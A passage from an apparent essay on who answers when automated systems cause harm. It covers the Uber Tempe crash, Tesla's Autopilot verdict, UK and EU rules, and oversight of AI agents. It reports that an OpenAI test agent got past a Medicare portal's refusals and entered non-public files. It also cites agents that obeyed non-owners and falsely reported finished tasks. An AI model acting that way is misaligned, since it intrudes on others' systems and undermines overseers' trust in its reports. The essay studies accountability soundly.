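Insurance also does not replace a doctor's licence, because a doctor who keeps renewing drugs carelessly can lose the right to practise, however well insured he is. The state's slides list an AI licence as a long-term option, with training, a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Losing the licence would not deter the AI itself, but Doctronic would lose the income from the AI's renewals.

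## Safety drivers and self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often put a person behind the wheel to take over if the software makes a mistake. This safety driver is responsible for supervising the car and sometimes has only a few seconds to step in. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. The driver was later convicted of a crime, but Uber was never charged.

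### What the car detected

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any marked crossing, as a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's software approached at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed from the car's data. The table draws on its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

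| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
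| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

The software never recognised the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside marked crossings, although Uber knew that people did this and trained its drivers to look out for them.

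Uber had added the one-second pause so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car could not choose between conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated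 the scene with a dummy on a closed course and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

### What the driver and her managers were doing

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that she was looking down towards where she had put a phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it, and the car covered more than 300 feet in between. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

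Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber could have used the camera footage to check how well the remaining driver was coping, but managers rarely watched it, and usually only after someone had reported a driver. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone ban. They dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received a reward for good performance.

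Uber had performed part of its selection duty, since Vasquez had three weeks of training, but it supervised her poorly. Its correction duty required more than punishing individual drivers. Its infrequent checks had caught 18 offenders, so Uber should have asked how many other drivers were using their phones. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, at no more than 25 mph, it put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber could presumably have done much of this earlier.

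The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails, as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault in these findings, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

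### Probation for the driver, no charges for Uber

The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber, so the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county decided whether to charge the company. She wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether she found the evidence too weak or thought criminal law did not cover what Uber had done. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB's final report.

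Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer said "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen" and argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee.

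Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Meyer (2019) reported. But the criminal courts dealt only with the safety driver, not with the people who had decided that she should be in the car alone.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. It argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system's actions. The term *moral crumple zone* refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its summary of the idea that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

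This is how the third liability shield works, the claim that "the human supervisor should have caught it". An organisation gives a residual duty to someone poorly placed to perform it. When something goes wrong, the supervisor has clearly breached the duty, and people pay less attention to the decisions that made the breach likely. This can happen even if the organisation didn't plan it. Uber may have believed that one driver with a tablet was enough.

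Elish's idea suggests that a person has a duty to supervise a machine only if they have time to notice a problem and respond, enough information to recognise it, and the power to stop or override the machine. The organisation has to arrange all three in advance. If it gives the job to someone who lacks one of them, the duty to supervise stays with the organisation.

Vasquez seems to have met the condition on the night of the crash. She could have taken control by touching the brake or the wheel, and she had two to four seconds to do so. The car gave her almost no sign that its software was having trouble, but she could have seen Herzberg for herself. When police re-enacted the approach, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look. Vasquez is therefore a less clear example of a moral crumple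 zone than the fact that only she was sentenced might suggest.

The condition is harder to meet over a whole shift. The NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems and concluded that humans are "very poor at this task" and notice failures less often when failures are rare. A driver might keep her phone in her bag and her eyes on the road, but let her mind wander for three seconds after hours of uneventful driving. She would have had as much time as Vasquez, but Uber had no good reason to expect anyone to stay ready to use it all night. Blaming her for the death would be a much clearer case of what Elish describes.

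### "One job and one job only"

A natural reply is that Vasquez had accepted the job and wasn't doing it. The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez had been trained and knew that Uber banned phones. According to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, she had driven out of the garage past a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait".

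Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. They said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If that is true, the distraction was at least connected to her work. But it doesn't fit her earlier statement to the NTSB that she was using the tablet, which the tablet's data also contradicted.

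The prosecutor was also wrong about the job. When Uber removed the second employee, it gave Vasquez two tasks, and one of them, on a tablet, required her to look away from the road now and then. This does little to excuse her, because she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes.

Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by stressing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. But the two findings are compatible, because most people would struggle to watch an empty road for hours but can still choose not to stream a television show. The NTSB perhaps blurred this difference when it called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

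So the reply is fair to Vasquez, but it doesn't excuse Uber. If inattention is typical, Uber should have expected it. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Uber still had its own duty after Vasquez took on hers. Shares of responsibility need not add up to 100%, so Uber's share would be no smaller even if she were fully responsible.

### Benavides v. Tesla

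A Florida jury held both a driver and a company responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

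Tesla blamed driver error and denied that a design defect had caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. This defence was stronger for Tesla than it would have been for Uber, because the driver, McGee, was a customer using his own car, and Tesla did not set his hours or decide who sat beside him. He also needed no special training to know that he should watch the road.

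But Tesla had more control than McGee over how Autopilot worked and what it did when a driver stopped watching. It also had reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching. In 2016, a man had died in Florida when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a truck. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation had contributed to the crash, and asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. It has also warned that names such as Autopilot can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself. Drivers who are confused about this may lack the information they need to supervise the car.

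In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jurors awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation. They added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant and deter others.

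The $42.6 million in compensation is probably Tesla's third of a larger total. If so, the jury put the full loss at about $129 million, and the victims would have to collect the other $86 million or so from McGee. Very few drivers have that much money. Blaming the supervisor can therefore save a developer a lot of money even when the developer is found partly responsible. Goodin saw this weakness in dividing a bill by shares of responsibility.

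In February 2026 the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, filed a brief in July arguing that the verdict would expand product liability law by making manufacturers adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On the figures above, that limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

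The judges could therefore cut about $72 million from the award without disturbing the finding that Tesla was one-third responsible. That finding matters more for other companies that rely on inattentive customers as their safeguard, though future juries don't have to assign the same percentage.

### The UK's division of duties

The UK Parliament has tried to divide responsibility before a crash happens, through the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself.

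Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, such as its manufacturer. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau says this entity is responsible for how the car drives and will be identified in a public register. A regulator can fine the entity, suspend the car's authorisation, or order the entity to correct a fault or compensate people. According to Ashfords, another law firm, the entity may also face criminal liability if it gives false safety information and someone dies or is seriously injured.

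The *user-in-charge* is the person who is in the car and in a position to take control, but is not controlling it. Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes her immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light while she is looking out of the side window, she has committed no driving offence, and the regulator has to take the matter up with the company. The immunity has some exceptions, and where it doesn't apply, the Act treats her as the driver. For example, she must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy.

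This division fits the condition on supervision well. The company can test the software, collect reports from every car it has sold and correct faults, so it answers for the driving. The user keeps duties that she can perform without watching the road. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it. Victims also don't have to wait for the regulator, because a 2018 law makes insurers responsible for compensating people whom automated vehicles injure, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains.

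Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the user's immunity had still not taken effect that August. It protects nobody until ministers bring it into force.

Even then, the Act's immunity would not protect someone in McGee's position or Vasquez's. Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road, as Uber's test car did, so neither would qualify as self-driving under the Act. The immunity covers only people the law allows to stop watching. People whose attention drifts while they supervise an almost reliable machine remain responsible as drivers. A manufacturer can keep them responsible by selling its system as driver assistance and never applying for authorisation.

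## The EU AI Act and agents too fast to watch

The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives duties of selection, supervision and correction to the organisations that build and use "high-risk" AI systems. These duties have not taken effect yet. Supervision will probably be the hardest for anyone who uses an AI agent, because an agent can take hundreds of small actions a day, each of which may look reasonable on its own.

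### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Some high-risk systems are safety components of products such as lifts. Others are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the design requirements for human oversight, and its *Article 26* lists what operators must do. The Act also requires developers to keep monitoring systems after selling them, as defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The table sorts these requirements into the three residual duties, although some could fit more than one.

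| Residual duty | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively; build in safeguards or tell the operator which ones to adopt | Follow the instructions for use; appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support; use relevant and representative input data |
| Supervision | Collect and review experience from systems in use | Monitor the system as the instructions direct; keep its logs for at least six months |
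| Correction | Provide a stop button or something similar; fix what the monitoring reveals | Suspend a system that may be dangerous; report risks and serious incidents |

Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires the developer to ensure that its system meets the design requirements. This fits Goodin's idea of a responsibility, because the developer has to bring about a result and can choose how. The operator's duties under Article 26 are mostly specific actions, so an operator that performs them all has complied even if the system harms someone.

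Following the developer's instructions is not enough. Suppose a supermarket chain follows them exactly when using an AI agent to shortlist job applicants, and over two months the agent rejects most people who have taken parental leave. Once the chain has reason to think this use is putting people's rights at risk, it must suspend the agent and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. If the agent has breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights, the chain must also report a serious incident immediately.

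The rejected applicants get much less from Article 26. The chain has to tell them that it uses the system, but the article doesn't require it to tell them what went wrong or to make up for it. If they believe a rejection has seriously affected their fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles them to have the chain clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They would have to seek compensation under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

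The Act does help with one problem with Treude's coding agents, by requiring developers to learn from the failures that all their customers see. Article 14 also gives overseers information about the system and the power to stop it, which are two of the three things that Uber's safety driver needed. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the third, enough time to react, although the "necessary support" that operators owe their overseers could include it.

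Article 14 requires people to check each result before anyone acts on it for only one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other systems, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves open how closely anyone has to watch an agent.

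### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in products from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If the developer of the hiring agent sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design, and the supermarket chain will have no duties under Article 26. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, so the exemption may not last long if authorities treat a new model as a significant change.

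The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it, so Article 26's separate requirement for competent overseers matters more. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but Articles 14 and 26 do not mention agents.

### Reading every message or only the totals

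Baum and colleagues argue that neither of the usual ways to supervise software works for agents. Their example of a research leader's mail agent is probably not high-risk, but it shows the difficulty. If the agent handles 40 messages an hour and she spends 30 seconds checking each one, she spends two hours and forty minutes of an eight-hour day on checking and loses much of the time she hoped to save.

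She might also approve every message and still miss a problem that appears only across many of them. The agent declines a student's meeting request because the slot is taken, which is a good reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book ahead, so students keep losing out. The agent may also forward an unpublished manuscript to a researcher who asked for it and whose work it concerns. Half a dozen such decisions can spread the manuscript much further than she would have allowed.

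Alternatively, she could read a weekly summary. Suppose it shows that the agent declined 30 of 100 meeting requests, which looks normal. If she sorts the requests by sender, she finds that the agent declined 12 of the 15 from students, but those students have already gone without their meetings. The summary saves her time, but she learns about a gradual harm only after it has built up.

Managers have long dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on goals and limits beforehand and judging the results afterwards, advice that Baum and colleagues trace to the management writer Peter Drucker. This works with human assistants partly because they learn what the group cares about from training and colleagues, and because a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. An AI agent hasn't learned the job this way, and it may give a good answer in conversation but not act on it. The research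 leader therefore has to write down much of what a human assistant would pick up.

### Instructions that include reasons

Baum and colleagues call what she writes a *normative agenda*, and want it to contain four kinds of things. For the mail agent, they might look like this:

- purposes, with an order of priority, such as protecting her research time but putting students first when the two conflict;
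- limits on what the agent may do, such as never forwarding an unpublished manuscript outside the group;
- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as that students often ask late about things that matter;
- escalation conditions, such as asking her before it declines the same student twice in a month.

The last example shows how the proposal could work. Software can easily count declined requests, so she doesn't have to read every message or wait for the weekly summary. The agent has to stop and ask before it turns the same student away again. Utah's prescription system has escalation conditions too. For example, it passes a case to a doctor when the patient's records conflict.

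The considerations behind a rule matter because nobody can list all its exceptions. She may reasonably want the agent to decline unsolicited press requests, but not one from a long-standing collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. An agent that knows why she has the rule may handle this correctly. But it also has more room for judgment, which makes it harder for her to tell whether it followed her instructions, since "respect the interests of collaborators" is much harder to check than "never forward a manuscript".

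Afterwards, she reads the record to find out what her instructions lacked. She may realize from the declined students that she cares more about supervision than she had written down. She may also find cases where two considerations conflicted and she had not decided which should take priority. People the agent affected may raise objections she had not thought of. She then revises the instructions and repeats the process.

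This means some people may be harmed while she learns. It is easy to write a rule about declining students twice after a student has disappeared. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft instructions in simulations first, which should catch some of these problems, but only those the simulations happen to include.

The proposal also requires software that can represent reasons and exceptions, keep records a person can read, and apply revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues think current agents generally fall short of this, so high-risk ones should not be used until they meet these requirements. They leave open whether using such an agent sooner would also breach Article 14, because the article ties oversight to the risks of each system.

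Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and colleagues count writing the instructions and inspecting the record as part of that period, which seems reasonable for an agent that runs continuously. But Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar, so an operator who only wrote instructions on Monday and read the logs on Friday would still need someone who could stop the agent in between.

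### Four failures and who answers for them

When an agent does harm, Baum and colleagues ask where in the cycle the failure occurred.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the instructions are incomplete or unsuitable | She wrote nothing about students | The research leader |
| Translation: the software cannot put the instructions into a form the agent can use | It reduces "students first" to a list of email addresses | The developer |
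| Compliance: the agent does not follow the instructions it has | It forwards a manuscript because a stranger insists | The developer |
| Inspection: nobody compares what the agent did with the instructions | Nobody notices the declined meetings | The research leader if she skipped the check; the developer if the records are unreadable |

They consider compliance failures especially well documented, citing a live test by Shapira and colleagues (2026) that catalogued eleven kinds of failure in AI agents. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. False reports also make inspection harder. A research leader who reads only the agent's own summary will find nothing wrong, so she needs a separate record of what the agent did.

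The categories leave room for argument between operators and developers. Suppose an operator wrote "keep confidential work confidential" and the agent forwarded a manuscript. The developer may say that she should have mentioned manuscripts, which would make this a specification failure. She may reply that any competent assistant would have understood, so the software must have failed. The developer has an advantage because it knows far more about how the agent interprets instructions. It would be fair to judge her wording by what the developer had told users the agent could understand.

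Baum and colleagues, like Goodin, reject the idea that each additional person reduces everyone else's responsibility, so the research leader and the developer may each be fully answerable for the same leak. They don't try to settle the separate question of who has to pay.

Operators who write detailed instructions could also take on the developer's legal duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, this can happen when an operator makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether a normative agenda could count as one. Ordinary instructions probably wouldn't, because the Act's definition covers only changes that the developer did not foresee in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. If courts read the definition more broadly, operators would have a reason to write as little as possible.

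### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose none of the four failures occurred. The research leader wrote good instructions, the software conveyed them properly, the agent followed them and she read the record, but a confidential draft got out through a combination of messages nobody had seen before. Baum and colleagues would still hold her to *strict moral answerability*, the duty to answer to those harmed regardless of fault. The idea comes from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors.

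Being answerable does not mean she deserves blame. The draft's author can demand her reasons, and she can justify what she did by showing that nothing was wrong with it. Or she can offer an excuse, conceding that her instructions fell short but explaining why she could not reasonably have known. She can also argue that the agent did not cause the leak, or that her role never required her to prevent leaks of this kind. If none of these replies is true, she should acknowledge the harm or apologise. She cannot refuse to answer by saying that she doesn't understand why the agent acted as it did, which is one version of "the AI did it".

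The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for things they had an opportunity to respond to. If nobody could have foreseen the leak, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, each time she wrote or revised the agent's instructions, even though she had no chance to catch the particular message. When she restricted what the agent could forward, she was already responding to the author's interest in confidentiality.

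Kiener's reply explains well why the author should go to her rather than to someone who had nothing to do with the agent. It is less clear that she has anything left to answer for, since she used the earlier opportunity as well as anyone could. Perhaps she owes only an account of what she did, which settles the matter if she did it well. That account would still be valuable to the author, who otherwise can't tell whether bad luck or carelessness caused the leak.

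Goodin would judge her differently in only one of three situations:

| What happened | Goodin | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| She was careful, but the agent did harm | She has failed to discharge her responsibility, but was not irresponsible | She has met her obligation, but must answer to those harmed |
| She was careless, but nothing went wrong | She was irresponsible | She has not met her obligation |
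| She was careless and the agent did harm | She was irresponsible and has failed to discharge her responsibility | She has not met her obligation, and must answer and perhaps accept blame |

In the first situation, Goodin's view seems better for the author, who trusted her to keep the draft confidential. Baum and colleagues' view is closer to Article 26, which mostly lists what an operator must do, but it goes further, giving everyone the agent harms a moral claim to an answer. The legal claim in Article 86 covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems. Even a careful trustee, whom the law releases from paying for her agent's mistakes, could owe her beneficiaries such an answer.

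### When luck decides who has to explain

Two research leaders may write equally thoughtful instructions and read their records equally often. If one has a student who always asks for meetings at the last minute, only that leader ends up having to explain herself. Baum and colleagues accept that luck still plays a part, but on their account it now concerns whether her instructions happened to cover the cases that came up, rather than whether the agent happened to behave well.

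They deny that this turns bad luck into fault. She would have to answer for the harm in any case, and she can excuse herself if she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. This works in principle, but a missing rule often looks obvious after its absence has hurt someone. Under American trust law, courts should not judge trustees with hindsight, and anyone judging her instructions would have to be just as careful. Dated copies of her instructions and test results would help show what she knew at the time.

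### Can the paperwork become a liability shield?

Baum and colleagues also concede that written instructions and regular inspections could become "oversight theatre", which gives the appearance of control without the substance. They argue that their requirements at least make the pretence easier to spot. For example, instructions that give reasons look different from a form filled in for a regulator. But someone still has to read the records to notice the difference, and probably nobody will if only the operator sees them.

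A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says operators will be judged under Article 26 on whether they can show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate problems. The writer also reports that many operators wrongly see these duties as "the vendor's job". Asking for evidence makes sense because regulators cannot rely on an operator's good intentions. But the same records can also help an operator in court, as they can under California's AB 316.

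Suppose the supermarket chain instructs its hiring agent to treat applicants fairly and refer doubtful cases to a recruiter. The agent screens 10,000 people and refers none of them. At least one of those cases was very likely doubtful, so the referral instruction probably isn't working. The chain could still impress a judge with a written policy, complete logs and the name of a trained overseer. A court or regulator should therefore ask whether anyone has ever changed the instructions after reading the logs, and whether the overseer has ever stopped the agent.

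Article 86 and strict moral answerability both make such a file less useful as a shield, because the rejected applicants could still demand an explanation, but neither entitles them to money. Baum and colleagues say their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and that extending it to institutions would take further work. This is a serious gap, because most operators under Article 26 will be companies or public bodies. The supermarket chain might leave the explaining to its recruiter, even if her managers had dictated the instructions and given her no time to read the logs.

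The chain could also delete its records before anyone needs them. Article 26 requires it to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the chain keeps them for only six months and looks for patterns once a year, it will have deleted half the evidence before each review. An applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months after her rejection may find that no record of the decision exists.

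## Developers whose agents entered other people's systems

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI was the agent's developer, operator and delegator, so it had no customer or user to blame. The company discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until September.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site refused some of its requests,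 but the agent got in anyway. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it had chosen to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but had found no evidence that it accessed patients' records. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among what the agent retrieved, but OpenAI had told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of this either. Services Australia searched its own logs to check OpenAI's account.

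The table follows Information Age's timeline and adds a meeting that Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports, citing Guardian Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 55 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles; the breach does not come up | 75 |
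| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |

### Finding out and stopping

A developer whose agent may have harmed outsiders must do at least five things to correct it: find out what happened, stop any harm, tell those affected, repair the damage, and change the process that allowed it.

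OpenAI took 55 days to discover the breach. The company found it while reviewing billions of past runs, a search it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI apparently had no routine check that would have caught the breach, and might not have found it without that attack. By Goodin's standard this is a failure of supervision, although a gap between checks would not be a failure in itself, since Goodin asks only for checks "from time to time". The failure delayed every part of the correction.

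Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed it. Missing the intrusion may have been the agency's own failing, but that doesn't reduce what OpenAI owed.

By August, the agent had presumably long finished its task, so OpenAI had nothing of its own to switch off. But the weakness in the portal remained, and only Services Australia could close it, so stopping further harm depended on telling the agency. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted as quickly, the portal would have been offline by 17 August, 29 days sooner.

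### Telling those affected

OpenAI failed most clearly at this part of the duty. It sent a five-paragraph message to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it was sent.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says that the company first "wanted to understand more of the facts" and that its response "was not good enough". He also says it has learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explains that staff chose the inbox because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

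A sensible standard is to tell people as soon as they could use the information to protect themselves, and to send the explanation later. Waiting for the facts is sometimes reasonable, because a developer searching billions of runs will find many false alarms, and an agency that receives hundreds of them may stop reading them. But OpenAI needed few facts to say which portal its agent had entered, and Services Australia could have begun its own checks with that information alone.

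This standard is moral rather than legal. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. On Adams's account, OpenAI would have owed Services Australia an explanation even if it had done nothing wrong. Kiener's strict answerability supports the same conclusion, but it needs an added duty for developers to tell the people they must answer to about a breach, because Services Australia could not demand an answer about one it had never noticed.

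Two days after the hearing, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the email. Kwon had told the inquiry he didn't think they had, but would check. The discovery embarrassed OpenAI but adds little to the case against it, because people reportedly checked the final text and sent it themselves, and the email's faults were when it was sent and the address it was sent to.

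The government was slow too. The prime minister's office did not hear of the email until nine days after it arrived. A better-run inbox might have saved a few of those days, but it could not have shortened the 29 days OpenAI had already taken.

### Repair and a new process

OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia and supply evidence. The agency did most of the remaining work. Its analysts investigated overnight, it formed a team to fix the code, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform. Nobody has reported that OpenAI offered to pay for any of this. Adams's argument suggests it should, because OpenAI ran the test for its own benefit and chose how much risk to take. It is less clear whether the law would make it pay.

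OpenAI has done more to change its process. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI is also reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon's best evidence was another hack, involving the New South Wales government, which OpenAI had reported within 48 hours, a great improvement on 84 days. But if the hack was as recent as he implied, the new precautions helped OpenAI notice the intrusion but did not prevent it.

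### "Actions we did not intend"

An OpenAI spokesperson said that its models "took actions we did not intend". This is probably true, and intent matters in criminal law. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie names unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant federal offence, without judging whether anyone committed it. An agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the required mental state. Hattie expects that to be very difficult when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee.

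Reports disagree about whether anyone broke the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, calls the question unclear. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of charges is weak evidence that OpenAI acted lawfully.

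In a Californian civil court, AB 316 would stop a developer from arguing that its agent had acted autonomously. Goodin's three requirements show why the argument is also a poor moral defence. The complaint against OpenAI, which nobody accuses of ordering a break-in, is that once it sent an agent onto the public internet, it had to see to it that the test did not intrude on other people. To meet that responsibility, OpenAI needed good reason to believe that something would keep the agent within bounds, and it was running the agent without the usual safeguards. It also had to check that the limits were holding and correct any failure. It did not check for 55 days, so it could not correct the problem during that time.

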